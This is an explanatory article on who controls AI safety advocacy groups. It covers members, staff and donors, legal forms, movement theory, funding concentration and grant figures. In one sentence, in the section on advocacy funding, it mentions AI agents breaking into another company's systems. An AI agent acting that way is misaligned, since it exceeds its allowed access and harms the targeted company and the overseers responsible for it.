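# Who leads AI safety advocacy: members, staff or donors

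## The organisations and the dispute over who leads them

AI safety advocacy is organised campaigning for limits on advanced artificial intelligence by people who fear it could cause a catastrophe as grave as human extinction. Some campaigners want a treaty that halts the training of the most capable systems. Others ask for less, such as mandatory safety tests or legal liability for developers. Technical AI safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems controllable, is a separate activity, though the two share many funders and much of their history.

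AI safety campaign groups range from volunteers who hand out leaflets in their own towns to political committees that spend heavily on US congressional races. Observers disagree sharply about who leads them. Some critics say a few rich donors created the movement. Many activists describe it as a citizens' movement with hardly any money, and several scholars and journalists describe it as a project of experts that the public has barely joined.

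### From a research circle to public campaigns

The field began with a few people and a few donors. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, starts its history in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff at first hoped to hasten artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at any cognitive task, and turned to the dangers only in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford to study threats to human survival. The two groups exchanged ideas on mailing lists for years, which contributed to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the book brought the subject to a wider readership. The investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became that company's first investor,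 so the people who warned about advanced AI shared an early backer with some of the people who set out to build it.

Larger sums came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Many adherents later saw AI as both a great hope and a great danger, and took jobs at the leading AI companies. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute. From 2016 the field's main grantmaker was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

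Little of this was public campaigning. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent about a decade paying for nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and so trained people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls this the "inside game" and credits it with results including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. It adds that some of these results proved fragile, since the Trump administration rescinded the order.

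The change came in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and the heads of the top AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Campos and Schiff observe that a growing part of the field then took up methods closer to ordinary activism. That May, as PauseAI's *About Us* page recounts, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Only a handful of people came. By February 2026 about 300 marched through London in what da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, call the largest AI safety protest up to then. (Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief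 executive.)

In September 2026 the argument reached people who had never heard of any of these groups. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post and millions of readers learned that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the chance of extinction. A *Politico* poll cited by Forlini found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

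### Kinds of organisation

PauseAI is the main example of a volunteer federation. Its more than fifteen national groups share a name and founding documents and run most of their own work, while a small paid team coordinates international campaigns. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders, which outsiders often miss because of the name.

In a staff-run campaign, employees plan the work and ask the public to join in at particular moments. ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, briefs legislators and pays popular video creators to cover the risks. These payments account for most of its reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports just over 8,000 views for everything on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, compared with 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration. The Future of Life Institute works similarly. Thousands of people signed its 2023 letter, but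 signing gave them no position in the institute.

Encode grew out of a student network that Sneha Revanur started in 2020, while still at school, to oppose the biased use of algorithms. Its young activists and policy staff later took up catastrophic risks as well. Stop AI is a direct-action group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose activists have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest for it. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, which is one of the clearer differences between the protest groups.

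The members of coalitions are organisations. The Pro-Human AI Coalition lists more than fifty, including the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and AI Safety Asia. The five bodies on its steering committee are the AI research institute Mila, the Future of Life Institute, the philanthropic Omidyar group, Ergo Impact and Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded. The committee therefore includes both funders and campaigners, while private citizens cannot join the coalition as members.

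Election committees, such as Public First and Guardrails Alliance, are the newest form of advocacy organisation. They raise money to help candidates who favour regulation and defeat those who oppose it. Their main opponent has been Leading the Future, a committee launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. Less than three weeks before the November 2026 elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and that the safety committees had become "a major funding force".

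PauseAI's leaders sort the field using a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer. Moyer held that a lasting movement needs four roles: citizens who accept the cause as legitimate, change agents who organise those citizens, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue from the margins. Da Rui and Fournes cast PauseAI as the change agent and ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. They concede that the scheme is a rule of thumb, but it helps explain why groups with the same aim may have such different relations with the public, since reformers need experts whom ministers will listen to and change agents need large numbers of supporters.

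### Legal forms and what they reveal

Most American groups take one of three legal forms, or run two or three linked bodies to combine their advantages. The numbers refer to sections of the US tax code.

| Form | Tax-deductible gifts | Lobbying | Elections | Must it name its donors publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Yes | A limited amount | May not support or oppose candidates | Generally no, but a private foundation must list its donors and its grants |
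| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | No | Without limit, for its stated purpose | Allowed, if this is not its main activity | Generally no |
| Super PAC | No | Not its purpose | May raise and spend without limit, but may not coordinate its spending with candidates | Yes |

An organisation's legal form affects who can give to it. In the comments under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* on the forum LessWrong, a would-be donor said PauseAI US was the convenient choice because it is a 501(c)(3) and most of the donor's money was in a donor-advised fund, a charitable giving account that gives donors a tax deduction when they put money in. Account holders can recommend grants to charities but cannot use the account to pay for an election campaign.

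An organisation's legal form also affects what outsiders can find out about its donors. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* mentions a $1 million gift from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Public First. The rules on super PACs required the committee to report it, but the public might never have learned of the same gift to a 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4) can also pass money on to a super PAC, whose filing may then name the nonprofit but not its donors. The visible money is therefore a skewed sample that includes large foundations and direct gifts to super PACs but misses many individuals who give to charities and advocacy groups. Bodies outside the United States, such as PauseAI's European chapters, are subject to different rules.

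None of the three forms requires an organisation to have voting members. A board that appoints its own successors is lawful and common among American nonprofits of every kind, so the lack of a members' vote does not by itself show that anyone has taken over a campaign.

### Three accounts of the movement

The best-known charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks pointed to polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the American figure to "propaganda money". He also cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher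 on technology and culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extreme AI risk and traces much of their funding, more than $1 billion in all, to a few donors. Weiss-Blatt names Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX.

Weiss-Blatt claims that the organisations form a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. Sacks adds that the money changed what ordinary Americans think, which could be false even if Weiss-Blatt is right. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog on effective altruism, disputes both claims in Roytburg's article. He calls the landscape more fragmented than the two critics suggest, and says that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. A spokesperson for Open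 Philanthropy replied that the foundation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognise.

The charge has since become close to an official line. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, in one of several attacks by senior officials that Forlini collects. Effective altruism also has critics who want stricter limits on AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and calls for "humanists" to take the lead. Like Sacks, Williams treats effective altruists as the current leaders.

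PauseAI's leaders describe almost the reverse. They say the cause has plenty of experts and policy papers but lacks a body of voters whom politicians can see and count. Da Rui and Fournes report that a member of the European Parliament told them she agreed with them but could not act without public support. They say PauseAI has spent under $600,000 in total since 2023, across more than fifteen countries, and call movement-building "badly neglected". In mid-2026 they warned that their money would run out in October. Some of PauseAI's appeals have been correspondingly small. In one, it set out to raise €21,000 so that at least ten volunteers could receive €175 a month. Some activists blame effective altruists for the shortage. In the discussion under *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant complained that the early effective altruism movement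 would have embraced grassroots advocacy and that its adherents now "want to be part of building AI".

On the third account, researchers, policy specialists and professional staff are in charge, rather than citizens or donors as such. Campos and Schiff contrast this "elite-led project" with the mass movements around climate change and animal welfare. A 2025 report by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, similarly found most of the advocacy "insider-focused" and cut off from wider public energy, as quoted in Transformer. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the work has traditionally "excluded the public by design". A friendly critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, could until recently think of no major safety organisation except PauseAI that had tried activism or coalition-building.

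People who accept this third description disagree about whether it is a fault. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer cited by Transformer, argues that a popular movement would probably fall for crude slogans and confuse the policy debate. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks that specialists underrate people's ability to follow a complex subject, and finds some specialists "very rude and dismissive" about involving the public.

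### What "membership" can mean

Sacks, PauseAI's leaders and the scholars are all talking about a movement, which has no membership list. In the strict sense, a member has a formal tie to an organisation through dues, a signed code or a vote. PauseAI France has more than a hundred people who pay dues. Every member of PauseAI signs its code of conduct, but signing does not necessarily give them a vote.

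Supporters, who have no formal rights, far outnumber members. About two hundred people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI. Others sign a petition, join a mailing list, or use the federation's online tool to send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Staff can truthfully call all of them part of the movement, but few of them could remove a leader.

There is also a looser community that belongs to no single organisation and that anyone may join by taking part. Its members read the same forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and move between the same employers. Forlini's figures for effective altruism's "members", about 70% left-leaning and 32 years old on average, come from a 2024 survey of this community. The community has no settled name, and *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves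 only people working on AI safety. Some donors and many of the staff they fund belong to this community. A foundation and a campaign may therefore want the same thing because one funds the other, or because their people formed the same opinions on the same websites years earlier.

Who leads can therefore depend on which group one means. The dues-paying members of a national chapter might control that chapter but have little control over the global body that owns its name. A researcher who pays no dues might have more influence than any of them, through friends who make grants. The groups also differ in what they want. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI, but said that the organisers still work to keep the message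 to politicians on extinction.

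## What would show that members or donors are in charge

PauseAI Australia's organisers hold to a message that many of their recruits care less about, which would not have surprised the sociologist Robert Michels. He belonged to the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest socialist party in the world, from 1902 to 1907. His 1911 book *Political Parties* described how a party whose members believed in democracy had come under the rule of its own officials. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* quotes his summary: "Who says organization says oligarchy." Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) explains that a worker who becomes a full-time official stops being a worker and gains a better income and a higher social position. Officials then have an interest in the survival and growth of the organisation that pays them.

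Michels called this an iron law. If he were right, paid staff would end up in charge of any AI safety advocacy group that grew large enough to employ them. Jacobin criticises Michels but accepts that large parties at least tend this way. Because a tendency allows exceptions, one has to look at each organisation to see who leads it.

Michels studied a party that needed a mass membership, but many later campaigns did not need one. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, tried to explain how those campaigns worked. Sociologists had usually argued that movements form when people with a grievance come to share a belief about its cause and organise. McCarthy and Zald assumed instead that any society has enough discontent to supply a movement, but that the money, labour and organisation it needs are scarce. Their example was the campaign for Medicare, the American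 health insurance scheme for the elderly. The trade union federation AFL-CIO created a lobbying group that organised pensioners after the bill was already before Congress. The pensioners needed help with medical bills, but they did not start the campaign.

McCarthy and Zald avoided the word "member" because its meaning varied so much between organisations. They called people who believe in a cause its adherents, and people who give an organisation money or time its constituents. "Conscience constituents" are those who don't expect to benefit directly, such as the white Northerners who supported the civil rights movement. An organisation funded by such people can hire staff and needs little labour from anyone else. McCarthy and Zald called this a professional movement organisation.

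They described their theory as partial and drew mostly on left-wing American groups. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in her reading list for *Soc 924* at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls some of their hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful. Their distinction between supporters who stand to benefit from a movement's success and those who don't also fits AI safety badly. A billionaire who thinks AI may kill everyone expects to benefit from preventing it as much as any volunteer does, so donors differ from volunteers, if at all, in what they can do to the organisation.

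### Six tests

Research on movements and interest groups suggests six questions to ask about any campaign group. The table lists the answers that would support each description.

| Question | Favours members | Favours staff | Favours donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded the group? | People who were already campaigning together | An organiser who hired colleagues before recruiting supporters | A funder who commissioned the group or picked its first leader |
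| Who pays? | Many people, through dues they can withhold | Many small donors who have no contact with each other, or the group's own sales and fees | One or two funders whose departure would close the group |
| Who votes? | Members, who can remove leaders or decide policy | Nobody outside a board that follows the staff | Funders, through board seats or a veto |
| Who does the work? | Volunteers who also plan it | Employees, with volunteers following instructions | People hired for a project that the funder designed |
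| Whose agenda wins in a disagreement? | The members', against the leaders' wishes | The leaders', against members and funders alike | The funder's, against the wishes of members and staff |
| Who can leave, and what then happens? | Members leave, and the group changes course or loses its chapters | Members or a funder leave, and the group carries on as before | A funder leaves, and the group drops its programme or shuts |

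Disagreements and departures are the best evidence of who is in charge, because when everyone wants the same thing, an organisation that obeys its members behaves just like one that obeys its donors. But open disagreements are rare, and organisations have good reasons to keep them quiet. There are often written records of a group's founders, revenue and voting rules, so most of the evidence concerns these, although they are weaker tests and each can mislead.

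### Founders and payers

Outside money at the start of a campaign is too common to be strong evidence that donors are in charge. In 1980 and 1981, the political scientist Jack Walker sent questionnaires to 913 American membership associations with an interest in national policy, and received 564 usable replies (*The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, 1983). Of the 117 associations he classed as citizen groups, which people could join whatever their occupation, 89% had received outside financial help to get started, compared with 34% of the groups whose members worked in profit-making businesses.

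Walker's explanation is that firms in a small industry already know one another and can run an association for years without professional staff, while the likely members of a citizen group are strangers scattered across a country. Finding them takes staff, and the group has no dues to pay staff until it has found them. A patron pays the staff in the meantime. Among citizen groups founded after 1945, 68% had start-up gifts from individuals and 39% had foundation grants, and some had both. An AI safety group that started with a rich person's money is therefore typical of citizen groups in this respect.

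Groups that started with money from foundations or individuals were also more likely to be getting money from the same kind of source years later. In 1980 the average citizen group got 36% of its revenue from dues and 43% from outside gifts and grants, compared with 77% and 3% for the business groups.

Walker could survey only groups that had survived to 1980. He thought it likely that citizen groups died younger than occupational ones, and he observed that most citizen groups from the civil rights and peace movements that failed to find a patron had disappeared. A campaign that a few friends started with no money and gave up after a year would be missing from the sample behind his 89% figure. His survey is evidence that patrons help groups to last, but it probably exaggerates how many groups begin with one.

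The founder also decides whether the group has members at all, and this seldom changes later. *Replacing Members with Managers* (Edward Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner, 2011) followed thousands of American public affairs organisations and found that more than 96% never switched between having members and having none. A group that starts without members will probably never acquire any, even if its founder says it will grow into a mass movement.

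Dues can hide a group's dependence on a patron, even though they seem to be the clearest sign that members are in charge. Many members of the occupational groups Jack Walker studied had their employers pay their dues. Business associations also charge big firms more than small ones. In 1981 the 215,000 members of the US Chamber of Commerce paid an average of about $265 each, on a scale from $100 to more than $75,000. About 91% of the member firms had fewer than 100 employees, but the large corporations that paid the maximum dominated the board.

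### How concentrated is the money?

The number of donors is therefore a poor guide to how much a group depends on any of them. A better measure is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to tell whether a few firms dominate a market. To calculate it for a campaign group, write each funder's contribution as a share of total revenue, square the shares and add them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. The index is 1 if a single funder pays for everything, and it approaches 0 as the money is split equally among more people.

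A group might get 60% of its revenue from one donor, 15% from each of two others, and 0.1% from each of 100 supporters. The largest donor adds 0.6², or 0.36, to the index. The next two add 0.15² each, or 0.045 together. The 100 supporters add 100 × 0.001², or 0.0001. The total is about 0.405. Dividing 1 by the index gives the "effective" number of funders, here about 2.5. The group has 103 donors, but its income is about as concentrated as if it came from two or three equal funders.

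A club of 1,000 people who pay equal dues has an index of 1,000 × 0.001², or 0.001, and an effective number of funders of 1,000. No single person can threaten its budget, but the members don't necessarily run the club. If it has a self-perpetuating board, whose sitting directors choose their own successors, the index is still 0.001, and the members can decide only whether to renew.

McCarthy and Zald described supporters in roughly this position as "isolated constituents", who send money by post and never meet each other. They judge the organisation mainly by its own advertising and media reports, since they have no direct way to find out what their money achieved. Staff cannot ignore them, because income falls when they lose interest. But these supporters can only fund or refuse to fund the campaign that staff offer them, so a low index may indicate staff control.

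A small group of funders can have control even when the index is low. Jack Walker cites an estimate that in the 1940s about 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied about half of its funds. In a hypothetical association with 1,000 members and the same pattern, 50 firms each pay 1% of the budget and the other 950 split the remaining half equally. The index is about 0.005, equivalent to 190 equal funders, but the 50 firms could halve the budget by agreeing to stop paying.

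The calculation treats every funder as independent. If the three big donors in the first example all follow the same adviser, it makes more sense to count them as one donor with 90% of the revenue, which doubles the index to 0.81. This matters in AI safety because the field is closely knit. The same problem arises when grantmakers pass on someone else's money, because grants from three intermediaries may all come from one fortune.

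A high index shows that a donor could damage a group, but other evidence is needed to show whether any donor has used that power. Some donors give without conditions and never contact the group. A group with three years' spending in the bank can also refuse a donor's demand, whereas refusing would ruin one whose grant is up for renewal next month.

### Votes and volunteers

Voting rights are the most direct formal evidence that a group is member-led, but Michels's findings are the main reason to distrust them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, he found that ruling cliques ran the labour parties of his day even though the parties had democratic constitutions. So if members elect the board, as the Sierra Club's members do, there should also be evidence that they use that power. It matters whether anyone has stood against the leadership's candidates, whether challengers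 could reach the other members or headquarters kept the only mailing list, and whether a sitting leader has ever lost. If every vote in a union or party is unanimous, its members may be content or may have lost interest.

Having no formal rules does not guarantee that members are in charge. Jo Freeman's essay "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", which circulated among American radicals in the early 1970s, argued that every organisation has leaders. A University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list summarises her point that if nobody acknowledges these leaders, nobody may be able to hold them to account. Whoever has the passwords could still control a local volunteer group with no board, staff or grants.

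For much of American history, large associations gave their members a formal voice. Skocpol, Ganz and Munson (2000), in *A Nation of Organizers*, show that such associations early on adopted a common structure, a federation with representative government. Theda Skocpol later argued, most fully in a 2003 book, that American civic life had moved from "membership to management". *Associations Without Members*, in The American Prospect, argues that the groups that became prominent after 1960 were relatively centralised, had professional leaders and concentrated on lobbying and public education.

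If staff-run groups crowd out groups with members, each new professional AI safety campaign would make a citizens' movement less likely. Walker and colleagues tested for crowding out using a directory of American associations. They traced 4,832 public affairs organisations and counted how many with members and how many without were founded each year from 1965 to 1997. If crowding out had occurred, the share of groups without members should have risen, and years with many such groups should have been followed by fewer new groups with members.

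In the field as a whole, groups without members multiplied, but so did membership groups, which made up between 59% and 69% of the total throughout. The share of memberless groups peaked in 1968, near the beginning of the period. Among peace and human rights organisations, when there were more memberless groups, more membership groups were founded afterwards. Only the women's movement showed a slight sign of memberless groups displacing membership groups, and that came from the years before 1978. The two types seem to have helped each other. A research institute or legal fund can supply expertise that a membership group lacks, and membership groups give the professionals a base of support.

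The memberless groups were richer, however, with a median budget of about $319,000 against $100,000 for groups of individual members, so counting organisations equally understates the memberless groups' weight. The study also ends before email and social media changed campaigning, and a directory entry that mentions members does not show whether they vote. Walker and colleagues concede that the line between member and supporter had blurred, so Skocpol may be right about what happened inside membership groups even if the number of such groups did not fall. But the share of membership groups with local, state or regional chapters rose from about 21% in 1974 to more than 40% in 1998, which is evidence against her even on that point.

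It is easier to observe who does a group's work than who holds power in it, and they may be different people. McCarthy and Zald distinguished the cadre, who take part in decisions, from full-time staff who do not and from workers who give time occasionally. A volunteer may hand out leaflets every weekend for years without taking part in decisions. McCarthy and Zald also predicted that a group which depends on cheques from distant supporters would recruit the people it claims to help mainly for strategic purposes, such as impressing legislators. Such a group could still gather a crowd outside a parliament, so a crowd alone does not show that members are in charge.

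Paid staff do not always displace volunteers. Kleidman (1994) compared campaign organisations and found that staff had mixed effects in every one. They discouraged some volunteer activity, took over some, and made some possible. Local and national bodies may also differ. In a study of the John Birch Society, a right-wing American group, Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman found that local chapters depended on activists with their own projects, while the national office needed money and professionals. Local activists could resent sending money to the national office, and its donors did not necessarily want to attend meetings.

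### Quarrels and exits

Dissatisfied people can complain, argue or vote, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", or they can leave, which he called "exit". *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reflection on his influence, argues that political scientists have since come to favour exit too much and neglect voice, which Hirschman regarded as the more direct way for citizens to influence a state. Exit can be overrated in campaign groups too. Someone who pays a small subscription can easily leave, but a leader who sees a few names drop off a list may never learn why.

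Dissatisfied members may leave only in part. Eising (2017) used 100 interviews with national interest groups about their European federations' lobbying on 20 proposed EU directives. Some groups thought their federation had performed badly but stayed in it, while joining other coalitions or taking part in the public debate on their own. Eising calls this selective exit. Membership can therefore stay steady despite a good deal of disagreement, so one should also check whether members have begun to campaign elsewhere.

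When a donor leaves, the effect can be far more abrupt. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) was the largest radical student organisation in the United States in the 1960s. Jack Walker recounts that it had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966 and over 300 full-time field workers, but that its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers union. In the late 1960s SDS turned towards revolution, even though some of its leaders warned against going further than the union would accept. The union stopped the grants, and the staff and central office collapsed almost immediately.

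Two of the tests lead to different conclusions about SDS. When the union and the students disagreed, the union's agenda lost, so it is hard to call SDS donor-led while the grants lasted. But SDS fell apart when the union left, despite having 20,000 dues-paying members. This suggests that a donor may be able to end a group without being able to steer it. However, SDS was already fighting itself before the money stopped, and infighting can destroy a solvent organisation, so the loss of funding may not explain the collapse.

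### Selection or influence

Even complete agreement between a foundation and the groups it funds does not prove that the donor is in control, though critics of AI safety advocacy often treat it as proof. Donors look for people who already think as they do. If a foundation that wants mandatory safety tests gives money to a campaigner who has demanded them for years, the grant did not create their agreement. Economists and sociologists call this selection, as opposed to influence, in which the money changes what the recipient does.

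Jack Walker's survey illustrates how hard it is to tell whether funders choose groups that already agree with them or change the views of the groups they fund. Of the groups that received government money, 46% wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21% of those that received none. Walker concluded that agencies are unlikely to sponsor groups that do not share their basic political sympathies. But the same percentages would appear if groups had come to favor government more after it funded them, and a survey taken at one moment cannot rule that out. A third possibility, as in AI safety's shared forums, is that funders and groups got their views from a common source.

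The order of events helps show whether members or donors are in charge. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert used it in 1986 to test whether professional organisations and outside money had started the black civil rights movement. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture slides *Organizational Issues* (2014), they combined newspaper reports of protests with funding records and found that neither had started the movement, because black protest came first and outside funding peaked later. Jenkins and Abigail Halcli reached a similar view of American foundations between 1953 and 1990. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes their conclusion that foundation support was "overwhelmingly reactive" to protest.

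Jenkins and Eckert also asked whether elite money had co-opted or channelled the movement once it existed. Funders channel a movement when they steer it towards moderate or professional forms by choosing which groups receive grants. Jenkins and Eckert found that most of the elite money had gone to moderates. Herbert Haines, who studied the same movement, argued that the radicals' militancy had raised the moderates' income. So the funders did not create the movement and may not have changed anyone's mind, but they helped decide which parts of it could afford offices and lawyers.

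A foundation can change the balance of a movement through selection, by funding groups that already agree with it. For example, ten AI campaign groups might have two paid staff each, with five groups wanting a halt to the training of advanced systems and five wanting safety tests. If a foundation that prefers tests pays for eight more people at each group that wants them, the movement goes from 10 paid campaigners on each side to 50 for tests and 10 for a halt. No group has changed its position, so the foundation hasn't bought anybody's opinion, but it still has a large influence over the movement. Critics and defenders of the donors can easily misunderstand each other here, because the critics are thinking of the movement and the defenders of the individual group.

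Showing that members or donors influenced a group requires a change of position that the group would not otherwise have made. The best-known possible example is the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, whose main campaign in the early twentieth century was against lynching and mob violence. Megan Ming Francis (2019) argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that its biggest funder, the Garland Fund, helped turn it towards education. The fund wanted work on segregated schools and the NAACP was short of money, which put its leaders "in a difficult bind", as Francis is quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy*. The NAACP's agenda then gradually shifted in the direction the fund preferred.

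This is much stronger evidence than shared aims, because the NAACP had a different priority beforehand and the donor's preference was known. It is still weaker than an experiment, because nobody can observe what the NAACP would have done without the money. The shift was also gradual, so its leaders may have found their own reasons for it. The Forge, a magazine for community organisers, interprets the history as one of mutual influence between funders and the movement.

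Even the order of grants and positions can mislead, because a group that hopes for a grant may soften its demands before it applies. Grant applications and internal drafts would reveal this, but they aren't published. It is easier to see what happens when a donor changes its mind. If the groups it funds follow within a year or two, while groups with the same original views and no grant stay where they were, the donor's selection of groups that already agreed with it cannot explain the change. What a campaign's leaders wrote before they met their funders is also useful evidence. A founder who publicly called for a pause before receiving any grant did not get the idea from the grant, though the foundation may well have chosen that founder over others who wanted something else.

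## What grant records, tax filings and election filings show

Donors seldom explain publicly why they chose one group over another, but many leave a record of what they paid. Large foundations publish lists of their grants, American nonprofits file a tax return every year, and super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. But a charity can file its return more than ten months after the end of the year it covers, and the public copy normally omits its donors' names. Finding out who funds a charity therefore usually means searching funders' lists for its name and adding up the grants.

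### The large grantmakers

One foundation supplies most of the money for AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, gives figures for the main funders, though its compiler calls many of them best guesses. The figures cover research and training as well as advocacy.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | AI safety giving in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
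| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| Manifund | Donors who use its open platform | $6m | $6m |
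| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250m |

Six of these funders gave a total of about $541 million in 2025, and 74% of it came from Coefficient Giving. The Herfindahl index for the six is about 0.57, equivalent to fewer than two funders of equal size. The forecasts for 2026 would lower it to about 0.39, equivalent to between two and three equal funders, mainly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing fast. But the forecasts are rough, and Longview's is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year.

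Coefficient made 226 public AI grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each, for a total of about $400 million. It usually finds grantees through its own research, so campaigners who want its money often have to wait for it to take an interest in them. The total could be too high or too low, because the compiler added up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, one of which also covers other global catastrophic risks, and had no figure for unpublished grants.

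AI is only one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced money for the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, on top of $1 billion for 2026. That $1 billion equals the bulletin's forecast of Coefficient's spending on AI safety.

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made 89 grants in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Tallinn gives far less than Moskovitz, but his published priorities are close to what many campaigners demand. They include speed limits for AI, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. His fund's average grant is also smaller. At about $390,000, it would suit a campaign with a few staff. Tallinn and Moskovitz are early backers of Lightcone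 Commons, a new fund that will choose grants by the same method as Tallinn's, so it will be harder to tell whose money a group has received.

The Future of Life Institute depends much less on any of these grantmakers. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than the six funders in the table gave in 2025. The figure depends on the price used, since selling that much of a currency can lower its price. The institute's index for 2021 would be close to 1, because nearly all of its income that year came from one person. But Buterin cannot withhold a gift he has already made, so the index overstates the institute's dependence on him.

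### How much of the money pays for advocacy

Grant databases sort grants by cause, which makes it hard to separate advocacy from research. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list that predates the foundation's renaming to Coefficient, puts everything under one heading. Five neighbouring entries total about $2.3 million. The largest is $1,557,000 for the running costs of Timaeus, a research group. Training for Good received $461,069, partly for a fellowship in European technology policy. The other three are $140,382 for AI safety bootcamps, $100,000 for a bootcamp at the University of California, Berkeley, and $59,400 for a research laboratory.

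None of the five grants paid for a campaign to win over the public. The fellowship comes closest, but it prepares people to work in policy, which is part of the "inside game" that Transformer described. Five grants from a long list are too few to show how the funding was divided overall, but they are consistent with accounts of a field that spent a decade training experts.

Research grants may still have political effects. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Its work is technical, but its findings on a rogue agent might influence a legislator more than campaign leaflets would. Counting only campaign groups as advocacy misses this kind of influence, but treating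 Redwood as a campaign group would overstate how much money campaigners have.

American tax law encourages private foundations to fund research rather than lobbying, because they pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying. A rich donor who wants to fund a lobbying campaign therefore does better to give directly to a 501(c)(4), and that gift will not appear in any foundation's list of grants.

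### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research David Sacks had used a year earlier, published a new funding total of $2.879 billion, of which about $2.04 billion (71%) came from Coefficient. Fortune (2025) described the earlier total of more than $1 billion as money for efforts "to study or mitigate" existential risk. The new total is similarly broad and covers far more than advocacy.

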